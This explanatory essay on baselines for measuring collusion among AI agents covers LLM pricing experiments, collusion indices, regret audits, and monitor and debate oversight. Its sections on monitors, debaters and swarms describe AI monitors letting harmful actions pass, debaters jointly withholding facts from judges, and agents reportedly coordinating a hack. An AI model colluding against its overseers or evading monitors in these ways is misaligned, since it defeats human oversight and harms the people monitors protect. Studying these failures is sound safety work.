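# Choosing a baseline for measuring collusion among AI systems

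## How collusion is measured, and what is missing outside markets

Collusion among AI systems is coordination between agents that harms a party the system exists to serve. The best-studied case is a market in which pricing programs keep prices high at the buyers' expense. Other concerns are that an AI monitor will let another AI's harmful actions pass, that two AI debaters will mislead their judge together, or that a group of agents will use a shared task to pursue their own goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that collusion has no universal definition, but the word usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense.

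Researchers measure collusion by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agents had not coordinated. This counterfactual is the baseline. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to compute, simulate or assume it. Economists use competitive pricing as the standard baseline for markets. There is no standard baseline for monitors, debaters or large groups of cooperating agents, and in those settings the choice of baseline can determine whether a behaviour counts as collusion.

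### The collusion index

The market baseline is based on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a pricing market, each firm charges its most profitable price given what the others charge. The opposite extreme is joint monopoly, in which firms charge the prices that a single owner of them all would set to maximize their total profit.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) computes the Nash equilibrium and the joint-monopoly outcome for a simulated market in which four language models each set the price of one firm's product. Each unit costs 1.00 to make. Buyers choose one of the four products or buy nothing, and a lower price attracts more buyers. At the Nash equilibrium, every firm charges 1.331 and earns 0.0815 per period. Under joint monopoly, every firm charges 2.054 and earns 0.2011, although almost a quarter of buyers buy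 nothing. Each firm can gain by undercutting the monopoly price. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three hold theirs, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. Firms that compete only once and pursue only their own profit should therefore end up at the Nash price, so profits well above the Nash level need explaining.

The collusion index expresses how far profits have moved from the Nash level towards the monopoly level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, applied it to learning algorithms in a two-firm version of this market, and Lee took it over from them:

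Δ = (observed profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the full monopoly profit. Suppose the firms in Lee's market earn an average profit of 0.16 each. The index is then (0.16 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.66, which means the firms captured roughly two thirds of the extra profit they could have earned through perfect coordination.

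The Nash and monopoly prices both depend on the market. With two firms instead of four, the Nash price rises to about 1.47 and the monopoly price falls to about 1.93, so a price of 1.47 is fully competitive with two firms but somewhat above competitive with four. Calculating these prices requires the costs and the demand formula, which an experimenter who built the market already has.

### Four choices behind the number

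A collusion index of 0.66 depends on four choices the researcher makes: who may be coordinating, whose loss counts, which outcome to measure, and what would have happened without coordination.

The index treats all the sellers as one group and averages their profits. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) also reports a figure for each firm, which compares its profit with its own Nash and monopoly profits. The two measures can differ if only some of the firms coordinate, because the market average blends their results with everyone else's.

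The loss that matters in a market is the buyers' loss, but the index is based only on sellers' profits. Under Lee's demand formula, four firms earn 0.16 each if they all charge about 1.69. They earn the same at about 2.38, which is above the monopoly price, because the lost customers offset the higher margins. The index is 0.66 in both cases. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, is about 0.68 per period at the lower price but 0.16 at the higher one, less than half of what it would be at the monopoly price.

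A price index built the same way as the profit index gives different values, about 0.49 for the market at 1.69 and about 1.46 for the market at 2.38. Lee reports both indices because prices that rise far enough above the monopoly level push profits below the Nash level, which turns the profit index negative even though buyers pay more than they would to a monopolist. Even a single price gap can look large or small depending on the scale. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents settled at an average price of $1.80, where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. That average is 22 percent above the competitive price, which sounds moderate, but it is also 73 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

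The last choice, what would have happened without collusion, matters most. The index assumes that firms would reach the Nash equilibrium if they did not coordinate, but firms can also miss it without colluding. Calvano and colleagues warn that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because they may come from a failure to optimize. They cite pricing systems that ignore competitors when estimating demand, and therefore misjudge how sensitive buyers are to price and may set prices too high by mistake.

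Agents can also behave alike without coordinating when they share a common cause, such as training data or a hard input, that affects each of them in the same way. In Lee's market, every firm that ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at exactly 2.50, and every firm that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at exactly 3.00, in all 220 cases for each model. No firm had yet seen a rival's price. Four Claude firms at 2.50 would earn about 0.13 each, which gives a collusion index of 0.42 before any of them had interacted. Lee computes the index over the last 50 of 200 periods, after the firms have had ample opportunity to react to one another, but a monitor that judges a single action has no later periods to use.

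*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, gives a formal definition that leaves the same four choices open. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) restate its weaker form in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. The definition involves at least two colluders, a separate set of at least one victim, and two ways for all the agents to behave, a baseline and an alternative. The alternative is weakly collusive relative to the baseline if every colluder's expected total reward is higher under it and every victim's is lower, regardless of the agents' intentions. Zeng and Rudzicz apply this to a four-player bluffing game in which two players can accept a secret communication channel. Those two are the colluders, the other two are the victims, points are the outcome, and the baseline is the same game with no channel on offer. All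 four choices are obvious here because the researchers designed the game. The definition gives no guidance on choosing a baseline in other settings.

### Monitors, debaters and swarms

A monitor is an AI system that reviews the actions of another, the monitored model, and flags the harmful ones. Here the suspected pair is known, and the loss falls on whoever relies on the monitor for protection. But the monitor has no natural payoff from passing or flagging an action, so there is no competitive profit to subtract. An evaluator can instead count the harmful actions the monitor missed, but then needs to know how many it would have missed without collusion. Suppose a monitor misses 30 of 100 harmful actions. Some may have been hard to recognize, and others may fall in a blind spot that both models acquired from similar training, so only any remaining misses could be due to collusion.

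*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a kind of leniency that is hard to place on either side of that line. Across four coding and tool-use datasets, monitors more often failed to report a risky or incorrect action when the conversation presented it as their own earlier output than when a user presented the identical action. Telling the monitor that the action came from the same model did not produce the effect by itself. This leniency lets harmful actions through without any agreement between two parties. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples, where it does not show up. A miss rate from such a test would be too low as a baseline, and the monitor's ordinary bias in live use could then be mistaken for collusion.

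Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. In the simplest version, from *AI safety via debate* (2018), both systems see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making statements, and a human decides who won. Each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning, and the two chances sum to one because exactly one debater wins. More recent designs, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), keep this zero-sum form.

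In a constant-sum debate, the debaters' combined payoff is the same whether they argue honestly or collude, so the gap between "monopoly" and "Nash" payoffs is zero and the index used for markets divides by zero. The definition that Zeng and Rudzicz use also fails if the debaters are the colluders, because no change in behaviour can leave both of them better off. Yet two debaters could still both withhold a fact that the judge needs. In this setting, it is known who might collude and who would be harmed, namely the judge or whoever acts on the verdict. It is not settled which outcome to measure in place of the debaters' payoffs, or what its value would have been if the two sides had really opposed each other. The judge's accuracy is one candidate. Agreement between the debaters is a poor one, because the rules allow both to give the same answer, and both may give it because it is correct.

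An agent swarm is a large number of AI agents working at once on shared or related tasks. Its members are supposed to cooperate, so exchanging messages about their next moves is part of their job, though the same messages between rival sellers would attract suspicion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the task of telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem. A LessWrong post is more bluntly titled *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*. The danger is practical. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days.

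In a swarm, the coalition, meaning the subset of agents that may be coordinating, is not known in advance and could be any group of two or more. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) tests "no collusion" against "at least one subgroup colludes". Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 such subgroups, or 26 for five agents and 1,013 for ten. Innocent agents can also resemble colluding ones. The simulated committees in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) have three to eight members, and the benchmark deliberately includes several kinds of innocent agents that resemble colluders in some respect, to catch detectors that rely on a shortcut.

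It is just as unclear whose loss counts. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures harm as a shortfall in the joint task that the designers set. This captures damage to the people who commissioned the work, but it captures damage to an outsider, such as a company that the agents attack, only if the designers wrote it into the task. The baseline for a swarm also has to be the same swarm without the harmful part of its coordination, rather than a set of agents that ignore one another, because its members would have talked and divided up work in any case. Somebody must therefore first identify which part of the coordination is harmful.

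### Candidates for the missing baseline

Researchers have several ways to supply the comparison, and one that tries to do without it.

- Equilibrium baselines carry over the market approach and ask what the agents would do if each pursued its own interest.
- Regret baselines hold the other agents' behaviour fixed and ask how much better each agent could have done with another choice.
- Baselines for debate compare the judge's verdicts with those that the protocol should produce when the debaters truly compete.
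- Design baselines start from the purpose of the system and take as reference either the best achievable result or a run in nominal operation, meaning the system working as its designers intended.
- Experimental baselines come from running the system twice with one difference, for instance with and without a private channel between two agents.
- Independence baselines ask what the agents would do if none could influence another, so that similarities from a common cause remain in the comparison.
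- Conduct-based approaches look past the size of the loss to what the agents did, such as punishing a partner that stops cooperating or concealing their messages.

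## Equilibrium baselines: what would self-interested agents do?

To compute an equilibrium baseline, a researcher writes down what each agent can do, what it can observe and what it earns, and then solves for a Nash equilibrium. The competitive price in the collusion index is the best-known example.

### The case for an equilibrium baseline

An equilibrium baseline makes its assumptions explicit. Anyone who doubts Lee's competitive price of 1.331 has to dispute the costs, the demand formula or the number of firms, and can recompute the price after changing any of them. The calculation is simple. The script sets each firm's price to the most profitable one given the others' current prices, and repeats this until no firm could earn more by changing its price.

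The calculation also does not depend on motives, which is useful with AI systems because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its action. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* defends leaving motives out when studying markets, on the grounds that high prices harm buyers whatever process inside the model led to them, and that nobody can yet read that process well enough to judge it.

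Foxabbott and colleagues extended the idea beyond markets, to partially observable stochastic games. At each step of such a game the world is in some state, each agent sees part of it and chooses an action, and the actions together determine everyone's rewards and the next state. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has seen, and a joint policy π assigns a policy to every agent. Agent k's expected return is

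U^k(π) = E[ r₀^k + γ r₁^k + γ² r₂^k + … ]

where r_t^k is its reward at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In this notation, weak collusion means that U^j(π′) > U^j(π) for every colluder j and U^i(π′) < U^i(π) for every victim i, where π is the baseline and π′ the alternative. As Zeng and Rudzicz restate the definition, strong collusion also requires both π and π′ to be Nash equilibria. The condition on π stops a researcher from choosing a baseline in which agents act against their own interests, which would make ordinary behaviour look collusive. The condition on π′ means that no colluder would gain by breaking ranks.

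The strong version is hard to apply. Zeng and Rudzicz tested only the weak version in their experiments, because language models need not play equilibria and checking the condition would have required a separate analysis. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, point out that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, since researchers know of no efficient method that works for every game. An equilibrium baseline is easy to compute for four sellers with a known demand formula, but may be infeasible for a large group of agents working on an open-ended task.

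The general definition also applies only if the victims are players in the game. Buyers in Lee's market are only a demand formula, so a researcher would have to add them as agents with their own rewards. Sivachandran and Paleja instead give outsiders a separate welfare function. They classify behaviour as collusive if it leaves outsiders worse off than Nash play would and the agents sustain it by punishing any agent that deviates.

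### One market, many equilibria

Lee's market has a single competitive price only if the firms meet once. In the experiment they meet 200 times, without knowing how many rounds the game will last. Firms that meet repeatedly can base their prices on what rivals did in earlier rounds, which creates many more equilibria.

Suppose all four firms charge the monopoly price of 2.054 until one undercuts, and then charge the competitive price forever. Each firm earns 0.2011 per period until then. A firm that makes the most profitable undercut, to about 1.60, earns roughly 0.355 for one period and 0.0815 in every period after that. Let δ be the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. If δ is 0.95, staying at the monopoly price is worth 0.2011 / 0.05, or about 4.02, and undercutting is worth 0.355 + 0.95 × 0.0815 / 0.05, or about 1.90. No firm gains by departing from this strategy,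 so charging the monopoly price is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Firms can sustain a high price in this way whenever

δ ≥ (undercutting profit − high-price profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

which for the monopoly price in Lee's market is about 0.56. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* derives a threshold of this form for two sellers and proves that it rises with the price they try to sustain. Lower prices therefore take less patience, and for patient firms every price from the competitive one to the monopoly one can be an equilibrium. Self-interest alone is compatible with any collusion index from 0 to 1. (Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss escape the problem, because all their equilibria give the players the same payoffs.)

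Researchers deal with this by convention, using the equilibrium of the game played once. Sivachandran and Paleja do so explicitly, while noting that the repeated game has other equilibria. The convention is reasonable because firms can coordinate without talking by reacting to a rival's past prices, and the one-shot equilibrium excludes such reactions. But excluding them is a judgement about what counts as coordination, and it does not follow from self-interest. The strong definition also leaves this judgement open. Four firms that charge 1.69 have a collusion index of 0.66 against the one-shot equilibrium, but show no collusion against a repeated-game equilibrium with a price of 1.69.

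### Four models against the same baseline

Lee kept the one-shot baseline and varied the models. Each firm ran on the cheapest model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. The prompt told each model to maximize its firm's long-run profit and did not mention rivals' strategies or coordination. The models could not communicate and did not receive the demand formula. They received the last 20 rounds of prices, their own sales and profits, and two short notes they had written to themselves. Lee ran eleven combinations of models, 20 times each. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for markets where all four firms used the same model, alongside the two theoretical outcomes.

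| Market | Collusion index | Price | Price index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Joint monopoly | 1 | 2.05 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 1.78 | 0.29 |

The GPT markets have the lowest collusion index and the highest price. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, well above the monopoly level. At a price of 3.00, about 93 percent of buyers buy nothing and each firm earns about 0.034, less than half the competitive profit, so the index is about −0.40. Four other runs ended near the monopoly profit and two ended with prices below cost. Buyers in the GPT markets did worse than they would have under a monopolist, but someone who saw only the average index of −0.15 would conclude that the firms competed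 hard.

The GPT firms' written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last. On average, the sellers earned less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium, so the typical GPT market does not meet even the weak definition of collusion. That conclusion seems right, even though buyers were harmed.

The Claude and Gemini markets look more like collusion. Claude firms settled on a common price within 10 to 15 periods, and 17 of the 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit. Sixteen Gemini runs did too, while the other four stayed at the opening price of 3.00, which the models described in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. But these prices were probably not an equilibrium, even of the repeated game. Across all their markets, once prices had settled, Gemini firms lowered their price in the period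 after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time, and Claude firms only 18 percent. Without a credible threat of retaliation, each firm could gain by undercutting the others. DeepSeek firms did this in markets shared with Gemini. They charged about six cents less and earned more, and the gap persisted. The Gemini and Claude markets may therefore satisfy the weak definition but not the strong one.

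Costs and demand never changed, so the baseline was the same in all eleven combinations. But the average index ranged from −0.15 with four GPT firms to 0.92 with two Gemini and two Claude firms, and was 0.02 with one firm of each kind. All the models received the same instruction to maximize profit. The equilibrium describes an idealized profit-maximizer, and these four models departed from it in different directions for reasons that need not involve coordination.

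### Patience and the number of sellers

If high prices depend on the threat of future punishment, agents that place no value on future profit should charge the one-shot Nash price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested this by telling each agent in its prompt how much to value future profit, using a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition. Two patient agents settled at 1.80, 22 percent above the one-shot Nash price. A patient agent paired with a myopic one reached 1.62, 10 percent above it. Two myopic agents charged 1.47, almost exactly the one-shot Nash price.

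This is good evidence for the baseline, but the result did not hold for a second model. In the same test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two myopic agents, instructed to maximize immediate profit, settled at about 1.05, which is 29 percent below the Nash price and barely above the cost of 1.00. At that price each earns about 0.02 per period, roughly nine tenths less than the 0.22 it would earn at the Nash equilibrium. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31, which is 57 percent above the Nash price but 121 percent above what the myopic agents charged, a price that is not an equilibrium.

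The same study varied the number of patient DeepSeek sellers from two to five. It measured every market against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. Its demand formula, which has the same parameters as Lee's, gives the correct Nash price for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Elevation above 1.47 | Nash price for that number | Elevation above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
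| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Part of the study's conclusion still holds after the correction. Prices still fall sharply from three sellers to five, and the five sellers never settled on a stable price. But four sellers priced about as far above the competitive price as two did. Five sellers no longer look competitive, even when judged by the lowest price any of them charged in the final period. The three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the joint-monopoly price for a market of that size. An equilibrium baseline has to be recomputed whenever the market changes, and this matters more for AI systems whose number of agents varies between tasks.

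### High prices with every channel closed

A price above the Nash level is usually attributed to coordination. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, present a model that rules out this explanation. Collusion normally requires some combination of communication, agreement, patience and the ability to carry out a plan of rewards and punishments. The two firms in the model have none of these. They do not communicate, they care only about current-period profit, they remember only a handful of estimates, and they know nothing about each other's algorithm.

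Each firm considers two theories of its rival. In one, the rival's price does not depend on its own. In the other, the rival's price is a straight-line function of its own:

rival's price = intercept + slope × own price

The firm estimates both theories from past prices, finds the most profitable price under each, and averages the two prices, giving more weight to the theory that has predicted higher profits. It then adds a small random amount to its price. In the paper's example, the Nash price is about 0.77 and the joint-monopoly price is about 1.67.

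The two firms' random price changes are independent, so the true slope is zero. But occasionally, by chance, both firms raise or lower their prices together several times in a row. Each then estimates a positive slope, as if its rival followed its price changes. A firm that expects its rival to match half of any increase above the Nash price finds it profitable to charge about 0.98. Since both firms have seen the same pattern, both raise their prices, which strengthens the apparent link and leads to further increases. Within a few periods they are close to the monopoly price. Prices then stop rising, the correlation fades, and one firm undercuts the other until both drift back down to 0.77.

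Cho and Williams prove that if the firms give equal weight to all past data, their estimates converge to the one-shot Nash equilibrium, which is therefore the right prediction for the very long run. But if the firms keep giving extra weight to recent data, the high-price episodes recur, becoming rarer as that extra weight shrinks. A collusion index would then be close to 0 in some periods and close to 1 in others, even though the firms use the same two algorithms throughout.

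The model is theoretical, with two simple estimating algorithms, and the high-price episodes disappear as the number of firms grows. It does not show that language models raise prices in this way, but it does show that a gap from the equilibrium does not prove coordination, even when the researcher has computed the equilibrium correctly. The authors conclude that joint price increases need supporting evidence, such as inside information about the algorithms. Under the weak definition, however, the episodes count as collusion if the buyers are among the players, because both firms earn more than at the Nash equilibrium and the buyers lose. That definition therefore suits a regulator who wants to know how much buyers lost, but not one who wants to know whether the firms worked together.

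### An inspection game for AI monitors

An AI monitor has no natural payoff, so a researcher who wants an equilibrium baseline for oversight has to assign one. Game theorists model oversight as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to check and the other decides whether to misbehave.

Suppose a monitor loses 1 each time it checks an action, for example in computing time, and loses 10 if misbehaviour goes unchecked. The monitored model gains 1 if it misbehaves unchecked, loses 4 if it misbehaves and is checked, and gets 0 if it behaves well. A check always reveals misbehaviour. The table gives the monitor's payoff first and the model's second.

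| | Model behaves | Model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Monitor does not check | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |

In the only equilibrium, the monitor and the model both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because if the monitor always checks, the model behaves, and the monitor can then save resources by not checking. Once it stops, the model misbehaves, and the monitor does better by checking again.

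Let p be the probability that the model misbehaves. Checking gives the monitor a payoff of −1, and not checking gives it an average payoff of −10p. These are equal when p = 0.1. Let q be the probability that the monitor checks. Misbehaving gives the model an average payoff of (1 − q) − 4q, or 1 − 5q, and behaving gives it 0. These are equal when q = 0.2. The model therefore misbehaves 10 percent of the time and the monitor checks 20 percent of the time. Since the two choose independently, misbehaviour goes undetected in 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent, of all cases.

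In 1,000 actions, about 100 are harmful, and the monitor misses 80 of them. The two sides have no agreement, and neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour. An evaluator who assumed that an honest monitor catches everything would attribute all 80 misses to collusion. Under the equilibrium baseline, only misses beyond those 80 would need another explanation. Even a monitor that misses 30 of every 100 harmful actions is strict by this standard, because the equilibrium monitor misses 80.

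### How invented payoffs move the baseline

The 8 percent depends entirely on the four payoffs. In general,

undetected misbehaviour = (cost of checking / loss from a miss) × penalty / (gain + penalty)

where the gain and the penalty are the model's, provided that checking costs less than a miss. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Misbehaviour | Checks | Undetected misbehaviour |
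|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| A miss costs the monitor 100 instead of 10 | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| A check costs the monitor 2 instead of 1 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| The penalty for the model is 9 instead of 4 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| The model gains 4 from misbehaving instead of 1 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| A check reveals only half of misbehaviour | 20% | 40% | 16% |

Suppose an evaluator finds that 6 percent of a model's actions are harmful and get past the monitor. That rate is below the baseline under the original payoffs, slightly above it if the model gains 4 from misbehaving, and more than seven times the baseline if the monitor loses 100 for a miss. Whether the rate exceeds the baseline, and so needs explaining, therefore depends on the payoffs the evaluator chooses.

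Surprisingly, a harsher penalty raises undetected misbehaviour from 8 to 9 percent, because the monitor can check less often and still deter the model. The overall rate of misbehaviour does not change, since it depends only on the monitor's payoffs. Real agents may not respond this way, given that GPT-5-mini missed the equilibrium by a wide margin in a pricing game with a much simpler objective. An evaluator could test this by raising the penalty and observing whether the monitor checks less.

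The burden of checking can be measured in computing time, but the monitor's loss from a miss is harder to estimate. A developer who trained the monitor knows what reward it received for each outcome in training, but the trained monitor may not pursue that reward in use.

The payoffs also determine whether a corrupt monitor counts as colluding under the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues. Suppose the colluders are the monitor and the model, and the victims are the users who rely on the monitor. In equilibrium the monitor's average payoff is −1 and the model's is 0. If the monitor stops checking and the model misbehaves 9 percent of the time, the monitor's payoff rises to −0.9 and the model's to 0.09, while undetected misbehaviour increases from 8 to 9 percent. Both colluders gain and the users lose, so this is weak collusion. If the model instead misbehaves 30 percent of the time, the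 monitor's payoff falls to −3. The users are much worse off, but the definition no longer applies because the monitor has lost too. With these payoffs, weak collusion is possible only when between 8 and 10 percent of actions are undetected misbehaviour.

A monitor that lets 30 percent through might give less weight to misses than the researcher assumed, but changing its payoff to reflect this also changes the baseline. If misses don't reduce the monitor's payoff at all, it never checks, the model always misbehaves, and the equilibrium rate of undetected misbehaviour is 100 percent. No monitor can exceed that rate, so none could count as colluding.

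## Regret baselines: did each agent pass up a better option?

To use an equilibrium baseline, a researcher has to work out what all the agents would do together. A regret baseline needs less, because it covers one agent at a time. The researcher holds the other agents' behaviour fixed and compares what the agent earned with what it could have earned by choosing differently. An agent that keeps passing up an easy gain may be holding back for a partner's sake. (Nakamura and colleagues use the word "regret" for something else, the shortfall from the best result that cooperating agents could have achieved.)

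Regret also avoids the problem of many equilibria. In Lee's four-firm market, a firm that charges the monopoly price along with its rivals has a regret of about 0.15 per period, the extra profit it could have made by undercutting them. The threat of later punishment can make monopoly pricing an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the regret calculation leaves that threat out. A firm has no regret when it and its rivals all charge the competitive price.

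### A standard that one seller can meet alone

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) argue in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a seller should be able to meet the standard for non-collusion on its own, whatever the other sellers do. Under their definition, a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market it faces. A seller that fails this condition may still be innocent, but an auditor cannot clear it.

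A regret baseline tests each agent separately, so the auditor does not have to guess which agents are working together. A group of ten needs ten tests instead of one for each of its 1,013 possible coalitions. The auditor uses data that the algorithm logs while it is in use, and so does not need its source code or test runs in simulated markets. Source code reveals little about how a neural network will behave, and a seller could hide collusion during test runs, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

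Holding rivals' behaviour fixed is the contentious step. Hartline and colleagues cite Judge Breyer, who asked in a 1988 case how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. An alternative measure, policy regret, compares the seller's profit with what another strategy would have earned after rivals reacted to it. Hartline and colleagues reject this measure because a seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation may have no policy regret. They consider such a seller collusive even if its caution makes business sense.

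### Calibrated regret

The measure they use is calibrated regret, also known as swap regret. An auditor who knew the profit from every possible price would calculate it as follows:

1. Group the rounds by the price the seller charged.
2. For each group, work out what the seller would have earned at every other price, with rivals' prices and demand as they were in those rounds.
3. Find the best replacement price for each group and the extra profit it would have brought, or zero if no other price does better.
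4. Add up the extra profit and divide by the number of rounds.

In symbols, let p_t be the price in round t, u_t(p) the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and σ a rule that replaces each price with another. Then

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ_t [ u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t) ]

where T is the number of rounds.

Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose unit costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and picks the better deal, or buys nothing if both prices are too high. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the sellers earn more in total at about 0.60 and 0.66. Suppose the first seller can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, a quarter of the total. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival charges everyone 0.66. The table shows what the first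 seller would earn from 100 buyers at several prices.

| Price | From 25 low-value buyers | From 75 other buyers | From all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.00 | 10.84 | 12.84 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 17.73 | 17.73 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 17.11 | 17.11 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 15.80 | 15.80 |

The seller earns 2.00 from the low-value buyers and 15.80 from the others, or 17.80 in total. The best single price, 0.52, would have earned 17.73, so the seller would pass a test based on the simpler best-in-hindsight regret, which compares its profit only with that of the best fixed price. Calibrated regret considers a replacement for each price the seller charged. A price of 0.30 is right for the low-value buyers, but replacing 0.66 with 0.52 for the others would have earned 1.93 more. The seller's calibrated regret is 1.93 per 100 buyers, or about 0.019 per buyer, because it declined to undercut its rival.

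A seller that is still learning makes mistakes, so the definition requires only that its average regret approach zero as the rounds accumulate. Known algorithms achieve this however rivals behave, so a seller can always comply. If every seller complies, the record of their prices approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint behaviour in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices, even given what that price reveals about its rivals' prices.

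### Why prices may move together

A correlated equilibrium allows sellers' prices to rise and fall together, which can happen without collusion. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher and every hotel knows what day it is. A definition of collusion that prohibited this would prohibit sensible pricing. Calibrated regret allows for it without requiring the auditor to know what information the sellers have. If a hotel charges one price on weekdays and another at weekends, the auditor groups the nights by price and checks whether each price suited the nights on which the hotel charged it.

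The same reasoning applies when agents act alike because of a common cause. Lee's Claude firms, for example, all opened at 2.50 before seeing any rival's price. A regret baseline measures only whether 2.50 was a good price for each firm in that market, so the match itself doesn't affect the result.

### Estimating profits at prices the seller did not charge

An auditor sees sales only at the price the seller charged. Hartline and colleagues use randomization to estimate sales at other prices. In each round, the algorithm draws its price at random and logs the probability of each price, the price drawn and the resulting sales. The auditor then divides the sales by the probability of the price that produced them. Suppose an algorithm charges 0.52 with a probability of 5 percent in each of 1,000 rounds. It uses that price about 50 times and makes 21 sales in those rounds. Each sale counts as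 20, so the auditor estimates that charging 0.52 in every round would have produced 420 sales, or a sale in 42 percent of rounds. The estimate is right on average because chance alone decided when the seller used that price.

The method works only for prices the algorithm sometimes tries. A seller can make any sufficiently robust algorithm auditable by having it occasionally pick a price at random, which slightly reduces the seller's profit. Estimates for rarely tried prices are noisy, so the auditor adds a margin of error, and a seller with too little data cannot pass the audit.

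The audit needs a lot of data. With ten price levels between 0 and 1, each used at least 1 percent of the time, and a target regret of 0.05, the theoretical bound guarantees 95 percent confidence after about 6.8 billion rounds. Fewer rounds may be enough, but the audit suits busy online markets better than an agent that makes a few hundred decisions.

The auditor may not know the seller's costs either. The proposed solution is to use whichever plausible cost makes regret smallest, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show how much regret this can conceal. They ran two simple learning algorithms against each other in the market described above, in 100 runs of a million rounds each. Prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was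 about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost and passes if the auditor accepts costs up to 0.30. Hartline, Wang and Zhang conclude that a regulator would have to investigate which costs are reasonable.

### What the 2025 refinement changes

The refined audit no longer requires a seller to try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the most favourable sales that the data allow. Since demand does not rise with price, the auditor uses the sales at the next lower price the seller has tried. Suppose the first seller charges 0.60, sells to 34 percent of buyers and has never tried 0.65. The auditor assumes that it would also have sold to 34 percent at 0.65 and counts the difference in profit as regret. If the seller has tried no price below 0.60, the auditor assumes that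 every buyer would have bought at 0.55. The seller bears the burden of proof, so a competitive seller that tries too few prices can still fail the audit.

The refinement also strengthens the case against best-in-hindsight regret. In the earlier example, the seller needed private information about buyers to evade that test, but Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which neither seller has private information. One seller uses a common type of learning algorithm that favours whichever price has earned the most on average so far, and the other exploits its slow reactions. Both charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, yet the best-in-hindsight regret of each approaches zero.

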